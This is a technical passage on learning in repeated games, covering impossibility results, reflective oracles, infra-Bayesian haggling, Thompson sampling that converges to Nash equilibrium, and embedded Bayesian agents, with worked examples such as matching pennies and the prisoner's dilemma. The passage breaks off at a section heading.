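The general argument for matching pennies uses a policy that predicts another policy and does the opposite. Suppose Ann's best response to her beliefs is a deterministic policy s, and Ben considers s possible. If Ann's candidates are as varied as Ben's, they should include the policy that works out what s would do next and shows the other side of the coin. If Ben follows that policy, and Ann can learn to predict every one of her candidates, she will come to predict his coins almost perfectly. She can then foresee that she will lose every round while she plays s. She could break even by tossing a coin, so s was not a best response.

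Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs have all three of the following properties:

- Learnability: if both players follow policies that the other considers possible, they learn to predict the course of play.
- Diversity: if a player considers a policy possible, they also consider certain simple variations on it, such as the same policy with the actions renamed.
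- Consistency: each player has a best response that the other considers possible.

If the first two hold, the third fails completely, and neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses. The result still holds if the players settle for very nearly the best responses. Most natural choices of candidates satisfy diversity, such as the set of all policies a computer program can carry out.

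Players can reach equilibrium without contradicting the theorem. *Belief Learning* notes that variants of fictitious play converge in many games even though the players' best responses are outside the set of policies they consider possible. Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, since players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every policy they consider possible. With this weaker requirement, consistent beliefs exist in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players gain by making matching choices.

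### When nobody knows the other player's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, place no restrictions on beliefs. Their players play matching pennies for treats instead of money. If both coins show heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milk shake. If the coins differ, Ann buys Ben a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like each treat, but not how much the other player likes it.

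If both players predict well, they can't both be certain what to show. If Ann is certain to show heads, Ben will predict this and show tails. But Ann would predict that and show tails instead. At least one player must therefore randomise. But a player who always chooses the better action will randomise only if both actions are exactly equally good, which almost never happens.

To see why, suppose Ann values a match on heads at 1 + x points, with the other results still worth 1 or −1. If she expects heads with probability p, showing heads earns p(1 + x) − (1 − p) on average, and showing tails earns (1 − p) − p. The two are equal only if

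$$p=\frac{2}{4+x}$$

For x = 0.1, this is about 0.488. Ann's forecast can't depend on x, because she learns nothing about Ben from her own tastes. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so she has at most that many possible forecasts. If x was drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it exactly fits one of those forecasts is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds, and for Ben.

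This simple argument applies to players who care only about the next round. Foster and Young extend it to patient players. In a game where one player's win roughly equals the other's loss, neither could expect to gain much if both predicted well for a long stretch. Each would then have to randomise in every round, since any player who became predictable would lose. That requires a player to be exactly indifferent between a long run of heads and a long run of tails, which again has probability zero.

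Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which both players randomise over all their actions in every equilibrium. The payoffs include small random changes that stay fixed throughout the match. For almost every draw of these payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium. This holds for any learning rule based on observed actions, whether or not it is Bayesian.

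When both players use fictitious play in matching pennies, each player's next move is usually certain, but the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, so an outside observer might not notice anything wrong. Foster and Young's result also depends on players acting on even the tiniest difference in payoff. According to *Belief Learning*, a version of fictitious play that only approximately optimises converges to approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game. Real agents can't detect infinitely small differences, so Foster and Young's result is less of a problem for them than Nachbar's, which still holds when agents make small errors in optimisation.

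### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

To escape the regress, Ann needs a way to find out what Ben's program will do without running it. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed one in 2015, called a reflective oracle. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs can toss coins, and they can put questions to the oracle too, so its answers may depend on its own answers. Leike and colleagues state the requirement for programs that output 0 or 1 as

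$$P(T=1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes},\qquad P(T=0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}$$

If the probability of a 1 is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle can answer at random.

The obvious threat to consistency is a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. Only r = 1/2 satisfies the requirement, because the program is then equally likely to output 1 or 0, and the oracle may give either answer.

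The program and the oracle are in effect playing matching pennies, and the solution matches the game's equilibrium. The proof that a single oracle can work for all programs at once uses an infinite-dimensional version of the fixed-point theorem that John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria.

Some programs may also run forever without output, so their probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 add up to less than one. The oracle can assign the missing probability to either output, as long as its answers are consistent. Every program with access to the oracle therefore corresponds to a proper policy, and these policies will be Ann and Ben's candidates.

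### How the set comes to contain its own best responses

The set contains every policy that an ordinary program can carry out, including tit-for-tat. To solve the grain of truth problem, it must also contain Ann's forecast and her best response.

Ann's forecast averages all the policies in the set, weighted by her beliefs. A program with access to the oracle can calculate this average by finding each policy's probabilities through a series of yes-or-no questions, narrowing the range each time. Wyeth and colleagues show that the set contains a policy ζ that, for every policy π in the set, gives each sequence of actions at least some fixed fraction c of the probability that π gives it. The same inequality limited the log loss of an averaged forecast, so a player who forecasts with ζ has a log loss at most ln(1/c) higher than a player who knew the true policy.

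Choosing a best response is harder than it sounds. A program can estimate the values of heads and tails more and more precisely, but if they are exactly equal it will never find out. Ann instead writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(V_{\text{heads}}-V_{\text{tails}}+1\right)$$

where the values lie between 0 and 1, and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. Suppose only the next round counts, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and she forecasts heads with probability 0.6. The values are 0.6 and 0.4, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.6, the oracle says yes, and Ann shows heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and Ann follows its answer. Either way her action is optimal, and her policy belongs to the set because a program with access to the oracle can carry it out.

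Because the oracle answers randomly in these ties, two players can reach an equilibrium that requires randomising, even though neither has a reason of its own to randomise.

### How the set avoids the impossibility results

Nachbar's argument requires a deterministic policy for the opponent to mirror. Wyeth and colleagues discuss a version in which this requirement is a condition called purity. For each randomised policy in the set, the set must also contain a deterministic policy that always picks an action to which the randomised policy gives more than some fixed probability.

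The set of oracle policies violates this condition. Wyeth and colleagues number all the programs and consider a policy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what program t would do and then does the opposite. If program t is deterministic, this policy is certain to act differently from it in round t, so every deterministic policy in the set takes an action in some round that this policy would never take.

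Ben can still ask the oracle what Ann will do. But if Ann's choice comes from a random answer, the oracle gives Ben a separate random answer, so he learns nothing about hers.

Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. It assumes that nature can change the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, but nearly all real numbers are uncomputable, and the set contains only countably many policies. The oracle can also create ties. Ann's forecast includes programs that may never halt, and the oracle assigns their missing probability. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this lets it make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

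The oracle thus builds in the coincidence that Foster and Young showed to be infinitely unlikely. This is why the result depends on how ties are broken. A player who always showed heads when the two sides were equally good would also be playing a best response, but Leike and colleagues note that deterministic best responses usually lie outside the set. The guarantee therefore covers Bayesian players who let the shared oracle break their ties, but not all Bayesian players.

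### What the 2016 and 2024 papers proved

Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that the set of environments an oracle program can produce contains both the Bayesian average over the set and optimal responses to that average. An environment here is everything an agent interacts with, including other agents. The next section covers the paper's main convergence result, which applies to agents that use Thompson sampling and don't know which game they are playing.

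The 2016 paper said that, in games whose rules the players know, convergence follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem if every agent also knows that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found this argument incomplete because the paper had not constructed the set of policies that the theorem needs or proved that it meets the conditions. They also found that the players don't have to know that the others are Bayesian.

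The 2024 paper fills the gap with a result about repeated games with computable payoffs. Suppose each player knows their own payoffs, uses ζ to forecast every other player, and plays the best response found with the oracle. Then for every ε, there is almost surely a time after which play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, two very impatient players both end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. The paper also extends the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number, so that players can have different sets of actions. It then applies the oracle to agents that predict their own behaviour, which a later section covers.

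### Computable only in the limit

No program can act as a reflective oracle. But Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is "limit computable", meaning that for each question, a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answer. We can stop the program at any time and use its current guess, but its output doesn't show how close that guess is.

Their program lists all possible questions. At stage k, it assigns a probability of "yes" to each of the first k questions, choosing from multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs those questions are about for k steps and checks whether the answers are consistent so far. If they are, it adds the next question and halves the spacing between allowed probabilities. If the earlier answers can't be extended consistently, it goes back and changes some of them. Each answer eventually settles, but the program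 can never determine whether it has.

This is far from a practical algorithm. Ten questions already have about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and choosing a single move in a realistic game would take more than ten questions. The theorem about known games also gives no estimate of how long the players take to approach equilibrium. Limit computability does establish that consistent beliefs don't require a device of unlimited power. For example, a reflective oracle can't be used to decide whether an arbitrary program will halt.

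The larger obstacle is that all the players must use the same oracle. Many different oracles satisfy the definition, and they can give different answers about ties and about programs that never halt. Ann's policy is guaranteed to be in Ben's set only if both rely on the same answers. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

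### Predicting only part of what the others do

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that expands on an idea by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, criticises reflective oracles for requiring every agent to pick the same arbitrary solution out of an enormous number. The post's alternative builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe some aspects of the world and leave others open. An agent then needs only a partial description that is true of the other agents, rather than a complete and correct model of them.

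In the prisoner's dilemma, one such description is "if I cooperated in the last round, Ben will cooperate in this one". It is true of tit-for-tat and many other policies, including some that model Ann in return. It doesn't specify, even as a probability, what Ben does after Ann defects. If it is true, Ann can secure nearly 3 points a round by cooperating.

In the proposed algorithm, each agent has a finite list of these partial hypotheses and does the following:

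1. It discards the hypotheses that contradict what it has seen.
2. Among the rest, it finds those that guarantee the highest payoff if true.
3. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to its prior weight.
4. It plays the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then returns to the first step.

The random draw resembles posterior sampling, except that the agent draws only from the most optimistic remaining hypotheses. The agent never runs out of hypotheses because the list always includes one under which anything can happen.

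The post proves that if at least one hypothesis on an agent's list is true of the other agents, and the agent is patient enough, it will do at least as well in the long run as that hypothesis guarantees. The agents can have different lists and priors, and don't need to share an oracle. But the guarantee is about payoffs rather than forecasts, and Ann may never learn Ben's policy.

When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma, each starts with the optimistic hypothesis that it can defect while the other cooperates. Both soon find that this fails and move on to less optimistic hypotheses, which is the "haggling" in the post's title. The post conjectures, with an informal argument but no proof, that two agents will usually end up close to an outcome in which neither can gain unless the other loses.

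The proof of the payoff guarantee relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that an agent can recover from its experiments, which isn't true if its opponent punishes a single defection forever. The second is that hypotheses, in this version, specify only which actions are possible, not how likely they are. The only such hypothesis that fits an opponent who defects at random 1 per cent of the time is that anything can happen. In matching pennies, that hypothesis guarantees nothing better than losing every round, so the theorem doesn't usefully protect Ann against a Ben who tosses his coin. The post's author hopes to extend the method to hypotheses with probabilities, which would need a statistical test for deciding when the evidence has ruled one out.

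## What happens when every agent uses posterior sampling?

A theorem shows that if every agent chooses its behaviour by posterior sampling, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, even if none of them knows the game's rules at the start. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes or which equilibrium the agents will reach, so they may settle on a bad one. Researchers have found definite rates for small zero-sum games, but mostly for learners that sample the game's payoffs rather than the opponent's policy. A learner that samples payoffs can keep losing forever to an opponent who already knows them.

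### Drawing a whole environment

Suppose Ann doesn't know the rules of the game, what earns rewards, or whether anyone else is playing. She chooses actions and receives observations and rewards. Her subjective environment is everything that determines what she receives, including the other agents' policies, and she can treat it as a single unknown. One of her hypotheses might be "matching pennies against someone who copies my last move", and another might involve three opponents who collude. She uses the observations and rewards to update the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.

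Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that does the following:

1. It draws one environment from its posterior.
2. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. It updates the posterior on everything it has seen and returns to the first step.

The effective horizon is the number of rounds that contain all but a small share ε of the weight the agent gives to future rewards. If rewards lose a tenth of their value with each round of delay, the horizon is 22 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 44 rounds for ε = 0.01. The algorithm shrinks ε towards zero over time, so later draws last longer.

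Keeping the same draw for several rounds matters when a plan takes that long to work. Suppose Ann gives weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that Ben will cooperate after she has cooperated three times in a row, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that he never will. Her chance of cooperating for three rounds, and so testing the first hypothesis, is 1 in 10 if she keeps one draw throughout, but 1 in 1,000 if she redraws every round.

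### Why the draws lead to an equilibrium

Good behaviour is hard to define when the environment could be almost anything. By one standard test, a policy is good if no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in one. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that this test is useless here because every policy passes it. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues use a more demanding test called asymptotic optimality in mean, which a policy passes if the expected gap between its future reward and the most it could get from that point on shrinks to zero over time. They prove that Thompson sampling passes this test in any countable set of environments that includes the true one.

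Write μ for the true environment, ρ for the one Ann has drawn, π_μ and π_ρ for the optimal policies in each, and V_μ(π) for the value of policy π in environment μ. Late in the game, the proof shows that with high probability

$$V_\mu(\pi_\mu)\;\approx\;V_\rho(\pi_\mu)\;\le\;V_\rho(\pi_\rho)\;\approx\;V_\mu(\pi_\rho)$$

The left end is the most Ann could earn, and the right end is what her drawn policy will earn. The inequality in the middle holds because π_ρ is optimal in ρ. The two approximations hold because Ann keeps trying both policies. The weight of the true environment never shrinks to zero, so she still sometimes draws it and follows π_μ. A hypothesis that wrongly predicts the results of following π_μ loses its weight.

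The environment can include Ben, and Ben can be using the same algorithm, as long as Ann has a hypothesis that contains his policy. This is again the grain of truth problem, and the reflective oracle solves it again. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program with access to the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling, provided the prior weights add up to one and a program can estimate them to any precision. Ben draws his hypotheses in private, but his policy still gives a definite probability to each action. If he last made a draw in round s, the probability that he takes action a in round t is

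$$\sum_\rho v_t(\rho)\,\pi_\rho(a\mid h_t),\qquad v_t(\rho)\;\propto\;w_s(\rho)\prod_{k=s}^{t-1}\pi_\rho(a_k\mid h_k)$$

where w_s is his posterior at the time of the draw and the a_k are his own actions since then. The weights v_t are what an observer would believe if they knew Ben's posterior and were trying to work out from his actions which hypothesis he had drawn.

Leike and colleagues combined these results in 2016. In any computable game, if all the agents use Thompson sampling with the same oracle, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches one. When all their policies are this close at the same time, the agents are playing an ε-Nash equilibrium. The agents don't need to know the payoffs, the number of players or even that there are other players, and the game can be one long interaction rather than a series of repeated rounds.

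### How a Bayes-optimal agent can get stuck

Bayes-optimal agents respond to the average of their hypotheses. They reach equilibrium when they know their payoffs and meet the other conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. When they also have to learn the game, they may not reach equilibrium, as Leike and colleagues show with matching pennies.

Ann and Ben each show a coin every round. Ann gets 1 point when the coins match, and Ben gets 1 when they differ. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Ben always shows heads, so she averages 2/3 of a point per round and he averages 1/3. Ann could win every round against Ben's pattern by always showing heads, and Ben could win every round against hers by repeating tails, tails, heads.

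Both can follow these policies and still be Bayes-optimal, because each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which gives high probability to environments where any departure from the current policy leads to zero reward forever. Suppose Ben thinks deviating would have this result with probability q, and that otherwise he might win every round. If rewards lose a tenth of their value per round, sticking to heads is worth an average of about 0.30 points per round to him at the worst moment in the cycle. Deviating is worth at most 1 − q, so he never deviates if q is above 0.70. Ann is doing better under her current policy, so she never deviates if her q is above 0.37.

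Evidence can't correct these beliefs. As long as Ben shows heads, the environment with the terrible penalty and the one without it produce the same observations, so their relative weights never change. He can have a grain of truth about Ann and predict her perfectly without ever finding out that he could win every round.

A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs would eventually escape. Even if Ben gives the penalty a probability of 0.99, about one draw in a hundred will be the environment without it, and he will then act as if deviating were safe. If he keeps each draw for 44 rounds, he will wait about 4,400 rounds on average for such a draw. His first win after deviating rules out the penalty for good.

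### What the exploration costs

If the penalty is real, the Thompson sampler will eventually trigger it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because once nothing Ann or Ben does can earn a reward, every action is optimal. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain something valuable.

Exploration can be wasteful even without traps. In one example, an agent has a safe action worth 1 − ε and n other actions, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, a Bayes-optimal agent that discounts rewards by a tenth per round takes the safe action every time and loses 1 point over 100 rounds. A Thompson sampler that redraws after each failure tries about 50 worthless actions before it finds the best one. Holding each draw for 44 rounds would waste far more rounds.

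The agent is guaranteed a low total loss only if it can always recover from its mistakes. In that case, and under mild conditions on how it discounts future rewards, its average loss per round shrinks to zero. An agent can't recover if it defects against an opponent who never forgives a defection.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues think a concrete rate is probably impossible for such a broad set of environments. Mistakes may also never stop. Suppose Ben has refused every offer so far, but Ann thinks he may start accepting them from some unknown round onward. No number of refusals rules this out, so even if Ben always refuses, she never stops drawing hypotheses in which he has just become willing and making him offers, though she does so less and less often.

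The guarantee covers only situations that arise. Leike and colleagues show that agents with an oracle can play a subgame-perfect equilibrium when they know one another's policies. In such an equilibrium, every agent would respond optimally even after events that never happen. Learning agents generally don't reach this stronger equilibrium. A Thompson sampler will test a threat if ignoring it looks worthwhile under some hypothesis it still believes, but it won't learn how Ben would react to an action that looks suboptimal under every plausible hypothesis. An agent that explores to gain as much information as possible would find out, but it would give up some reward to do so.

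### Which equilibrium, and whose prior

An equilibrium can be bad for every player. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with unforgiving candidates from the previous section, Bayes-optimal players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, and their priors determine which. Both outcomes are equilibria, but both players do worse under mutual defection.

Suppose there are only two of those candidates, one that cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever, and one that always defects. With the same payoffs and discount as before, a Bayes-optimal player cooperates in the first round if it gives the first candidate a weight above 1/17, or about 0.06. A Thompson sampler cooperates in that round only if it draws the first candidate. If either player defects in the first round, both defect from then on.

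| Ann's weight on the cooperative candidate | Ben's weight on it | Bayes-optimal players cooperate forever | Chance that Thompson samplers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | No | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No | 0.25% |

In the second row, the randomness that helped Ben overcome his dogmatic prior usually ends cooperation that two Bayes-optimal players would have kept. The theorem uses a richer set of candidates, including opponents that forgive, so two Thompson samplers might return to cooperation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

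The third row shows what can happen when two developers choose different priors. Ann's agent is ready to cooperate, but Ben's is pessimistic enough to lock both into defection. Neither agent's beliefs are unreasonable given what it has seen, and after the first round each is right to defect.

Differences in priors can also favour one side. Suppose two agents get points only if they choose the same option, Left or Right. If both choose Left, Ann's agent gets 2 points and Ben's gets 1. If both choose Right, Ann's gets 1 and Ben's gets 2. Each agent forecasts the other's next choice by counting its past choices, as in the Dirichlet method, and then chooses the option with the higher expected score. Ann's developer starts the counters at nine for Left and one for Right, while Ben's developer starts them at one for Left and three for Right. At first, Ann's agent chooses Left, Ben's chooses Right,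 and neither gets any points. After six rounds at most, Ben's agent has seen enough Lefts to switch to Left, and from then on Ann's agent gets 2 points per round and Ben's gets 1.

With Thompson sampling, Ben's agent gives in more gradually. Its chance of choosing Left rises from 4 per cent in the first round to 53 per cent in the sixth. Ann's agent, with its stronger prior, almost never tries Right. A developer who expects their agent to meet agents that learn therefore has a reason to build one that learns slowly. If Ben's developer does the same by starting the counters at one and nine, and both agents reply to their average forecasts, neither earns anything for 17 rounds.

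### Two samplers in matching pennies

Ortega and Braun studied two Thompson samplers that play each other without a correct model of how the other learns. Each agent assumes its opponent's action probabilities are fixed, samples a set of them from its posterior and plays the best response. They argue that the agents "lock in" once both give enough weight to hypotheses that correspond to a Nash equilibrium, because each then predicts the other correctly and has no reason to change.

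Their proof sketch considers the KL divergence from the equilibrium probabilities P* to an agent's forecast P. If w* is the agent's weight on the equilibrium hypothesis and the opponent is already playing its part of the equilibrium, the expected change in this divergence after one more observation is at most

$$\ln\frac{1}{w^*}-2\,D(P^*\,\|\,P)$$

Ortega and Braun's sketch doesn't prove convergence. They reason that when w* is close to one, the first term is nearly zero, so the whole expression is negative and the forecast improves. But the second term can shrink even faster. Suppose the equilibrium hypothesis gives Left a probability of 0.5 and has weight 0.9, and a rival hypothesis gives Left a probability of 0.9 and has weight 0.1. The forecast for Left is then 0.54, the divergence is 0.003, and the expression equals about +0.10. If the equilibrium hypothesis has weight 0.99 instead,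 the expression is still positive, at 0.01. When the opponent is already at equilibrium, the standard bound on log loss shows that the agent's forecasts become accurate, but this doesn't settle the case in which both agents are still adapting.

As further evidence, Ortega and Braun simulate matching pennies between two agents that start with uniform priors. Over 6,000 rounds, each agent's average estimate of the other's probability of heads settles near one half. Ortega and Braun describe this as convergence to the Nash equilibrium, but they show only one run, and an estimate near one half doesn't mean that the agents are choosing at random. After 6,000 rounds the posterior is very narrow. If Ben has shown heads 51 per cent of the time, a draw from Ann's posterior is above one half with probability 0.94, so she shows heads 94 per cent of the time. If Ben noticed this, he could win most rounds.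 Fictitious play, which Ortega and Braun's method resembles, has the same gap between long-run frequencies and current behaviour.

### Sampling the payoffs instead of the opponent

Definite rates are known for a simpler problem, a zero-sum game in which each player has a few actions and the payoff table is unknown. After each round, the learner sees both players' actions and a noisy payoff. With Thompson sampling, the learner draws a complete payoff table from its posterior and plays an equilibrium strategy for that table. It has no beliefs about the opponent's policy because it assumes the opponent will play well.

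*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) analyses this method when a single learner controls both players. The learner first tries every pair of actions once. In each later round, it draws a value for every cell of the payoff table from a normal distribution centred on that cell's average payoff so far, with a variance that shrinks as observations accumulate. It then finds a Nash equilibrium of the drawn table, plays both sides of it, and updates the cell for the pair of actions played.

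They measure errors by the duality gap, which is the amount the two players could gain in total if each switched to a best response while the other stayed put. For a game with a single equilibrium, the expected sum of these gaps over T rounds is at most

$$C_1\sqrt{T}+C_2\ln(eT)+C_3$$

where the constants depend on the game and the noise. If the equilibrium is pure, meaning that neither player randomises, C₁ is zero and the total grows only logarithmically.

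The difference comes from how errors in the payoffs affect the strategies. In a mixed equilibrium, the players' probabilities depend on the exact payoffs, so any error shifts them a little. The errors shrink like 1/√t after t rounds, so their sum over T rounds grows like √T. A pure equilibrium doesn't move when the payoffs are slightly wrong. The learner makes a mistake only when the sampled payoffs are wrong enough to change which action is best, and such samples soon become rare.

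Abe and colleagues also calculate the exact multiple of √T that the gap approaches in long runs. In matching pennies, it is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. With a standard deviation of one point, the gap would total about 450 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.045 per round. Over a million rounds, it would average 0.0045 per round. They prove that no method can make the gap grow more slowly than √T in the worst case.

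These results apply to players who cooperate in learning and don't cover games with several equilibria. Abe and colleagues report that a variant by Xiang and co-workers, also from 2026, allows multiple equilibria but has a weaker limit of roughly T to the power 3/4 and needs forced exploration throughout. Xiong and co-workers (2022) and Qiu and co-workers (2023) applied posterior sampling to zero-sum Markov games, in which the players' actions also change the state of the game. Jafarnia Jahromi and co-workers (2024) and Yueh and co-workers (2026) proved limits on the Bayesian regret of such methods, meaning the loss averaged over all the games the learner thought possible.

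### An opponent who already knows the payoffs

Thompson sampling can fail completely when only one player is learning the payoffs. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, prove this with a game that has two actions per player:

$$\begin{pmatrix} r & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The opponent picks a row, the learner picks a column, and the number in that cell is the learner's payoff. The learner knows everything except r, which it considers equally likely to be 1 or −1. The true value of r is 1, and the opponent knows this.

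With r = 1, the first column is always better for the learner, the second row is always better for the opponent, and the learner should get 0. If r were −1, the learner should choose each column half the time. A Thompson sampler draws r = −1 in half the rounds and then picks the second column half the time, so it picks that column in a quarter of all rounds and loses a point each time. The opponent always plays the second row, so the learner never observes r, its posterior never changes, and it keeps losing about 250 points every 1,000 rounds.

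Thompson sampling doesn't have this problem in ordinary single-player bandits, where a large loss also gives the learner information about which action is best, but here the opponent controls what the learner can find out.

The example depends on the opponent knowing r. If the opponent didn't know r either and used Thompson sampling, it would sometimes draw r = −1 and play the first row. If each player made its own draw, they would reach the unknown cell with probability 3/16 per round, after about five rounds on average. If one draw determined both strategies, as in Abe and colleagues' method, they would need about eight rounds on average.

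An opponent who always played the second row without knowing r would be making a mistake whenever r was −1. In that case the learner would lose only 0.25 points per round, when it should expect to lose 0.5. This gain would exactly cancel its shortfall when r = 1, so its average shortfall over the prior would be zero. A guarantee on Bayesian regret therefore has to specify what the opponent knows.

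The example doesn't contradict the convergence theorem for unknown games, because the two kinds of Thompson sampling sample different things. The learner in O'Donoghue and colleagues' example samples payoffs and prepares for an opponent who plays perfectly. A learner that also had beliefs about the opponent's policy would see that the opponent always plays the second row. The first column is the best response to that row whatever r is, so the learner would soon stop losing without ever learning r.

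O'Donoghue and colleagues propose two methods that replace the random draw with deliberate optimism. The simpler, UCB (upper confidence bound), fills each cell with the highest payoff that is still plausible and plays an equilibrium strategy for the resulting table. In the example, it would treat r as 1 and choose the first column every time. UCB's total loss relative to the value of the game grows roughly with √T against any opponent, even one who knows the payoffs and the learner's current probabilities. The other method, K-learning, has a similar guarantee on average over the prior.

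The experiments tested these methods on random games in which the learner had ten actions and the other side had five. The other side was either an indifferent "nature" that changed its probabilities every 50 rounds or an opponent who always played the best response to the learner's current strategy. The table shows the learner's average payoff per round over 1,000 rounds.

| Method | Against nature | Against the best-response opponent |
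|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling over payoff tables | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| UCB over payoff tables | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| K-learning | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Thompson sampling that ignores the other side | 1.16 | −1.70 |

The last method treats the game as an ordinary bandit problem, with one unknown average payoff per action. It beat the three methods that plan for a perfect opponent when the opponent was indifferent, but lost heavily when the opponent wasn't. Those three methods have the opposite weakness, since they don't try to exploit mistakes. Against someone who plays Scissors 60 per cent of the time and the other moves 20 per cent each, UCB learns to play all three moves equally often and breaks even, while always playing Rock would earn 0.4 points per round.

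Thompson sampling over payoff tables performed well in self-play at rock-paper-scissors, where both sides started with the same information. O'Donoghue and colleagues had no proof that it would, but a theorem by Abe and colleagues now covers the version in which one sampled table sets both strategies.

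## Can an agent's own behaviour be evidence about the others?

Under the standard rule, a learner doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about other agents. A theory from 2025 drops this rule for agents that may be alike. An agent that is unsure of its own policy can then treat its choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, which can make cooperation look better than defection in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. This conclusion depends on the agent's beliefs about actions it may never take, and such beliefs are hard to correct with evidence. Trained agents have learned to cooperate in experiments, but apparently for a different reason.

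### Why a learner normally ignores its own actions

The standard rule isn't obvious for Thompson sampling, but Ortega and Braun derive it. Each hypothesis θ includes a forecast of what the learner will observe and a policy that would be optimal if θ were true, so it gives probabilities to the learner's own actions as well as to its observations. Ordinary conditioning would multiply both kinds of probability into the likelihood.

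Ortega and Braun instead treat each action as an intervention, meaning that the learner sets its value itself. In the mathematics of causation, an intervention replaces the action's probability with 1, whatever the hypothesis. These factors then make no difference, and the posterior is

$$P(\theta\mid \hat a_{1:t},o_{1:t})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{k=1}^{t}P(o_k\mid\theta,a_{1:k},o_{1:k-1})$$

where the a's are the learner's actions, the o's are its observations, and the hat marks an intervention. As before, past actions count only as part of the history.

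The three-candidate example shows what would go wrong without this rule. After seeing Left, Left, Right, Ann gives weights of 0.34, 0.53 and 0.13 to the policies that play Left with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. She is the matching player, so she plays Left if she draws the 0.9 policy, tosses a coin if she draws the 0.5 policy, and plays Right if she draws the 0.2 policy. Suppose she draws the 0.9 policy and plays Left. If she counted her own move as evidence about Ben, the weight of the 0.2 policy would drop to zero and her forecast that he will play Left would rise from 0.60 to 0.73, although he hasn't done anything new.

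Ann is right to ignore her own move when predicting Ben, because the move depended only on the history, which she already knows, and on a private random draw unrelated to Ben. This argument is weaker if Ben runs the same program as Ann and she doesn't know in advance what that program will do.

### Putting the agent inside its own hypotheses

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a theory around this case. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", a complete rule for what the agent will do and what it will observe, with the other agents included. The agent starts with a prior over universes and updates it twice per round, once after its own action a and once after the observation e that follows:

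$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid h,a,e)=w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid h,a)}{\rho(e\mid h,a)}$$

Here h is the history, w(λ) is the weight of universe λ, and ρ is the average of all the universes under the current weights. The average forecasts both the agent's own next action and what the agent will observe. Ortega and Braun's rule would omit the update on the left.

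Meulemans and colleagues call this an embedded Bayesian agent. It predicts what it will observe given that it has taken each action, and chooses the policy that maximizes its expected reward under those predictions. They call this policy an embedded best response. It follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken, whereas causal decision theory counts only what an action causes.

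The method requires ρ to give every possible history a positive probability, because a forecast conditioned on an action with zero probability is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet it.

If the prior treats the agent's policy and the rest of the universe as independent, the agent's actions teach it only about itself. The paper proves that the agent's embedded best response is then the same as an ordinary Bayesian's. The two responses can differ only when the prior links the agent's policy to the rest of the universe.

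Such a link can improve forecasts. Suppose Ann has ten equally likely candidates for her own policy and the same ten for Ben's. She thinks there is an even chance that Ben is a copy of her, and that otherwise his policy is an independent draw. Each pair of identical policies then has a prior weight of 0.055, instead of 0.01 under independence. If their policies are identical, the upper bound on her total log loss, over her own actions and Ben's together, falls from 4.6 nats to 2.9. If their policies differ, it rises to 5.3.

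### When cooperation looks better

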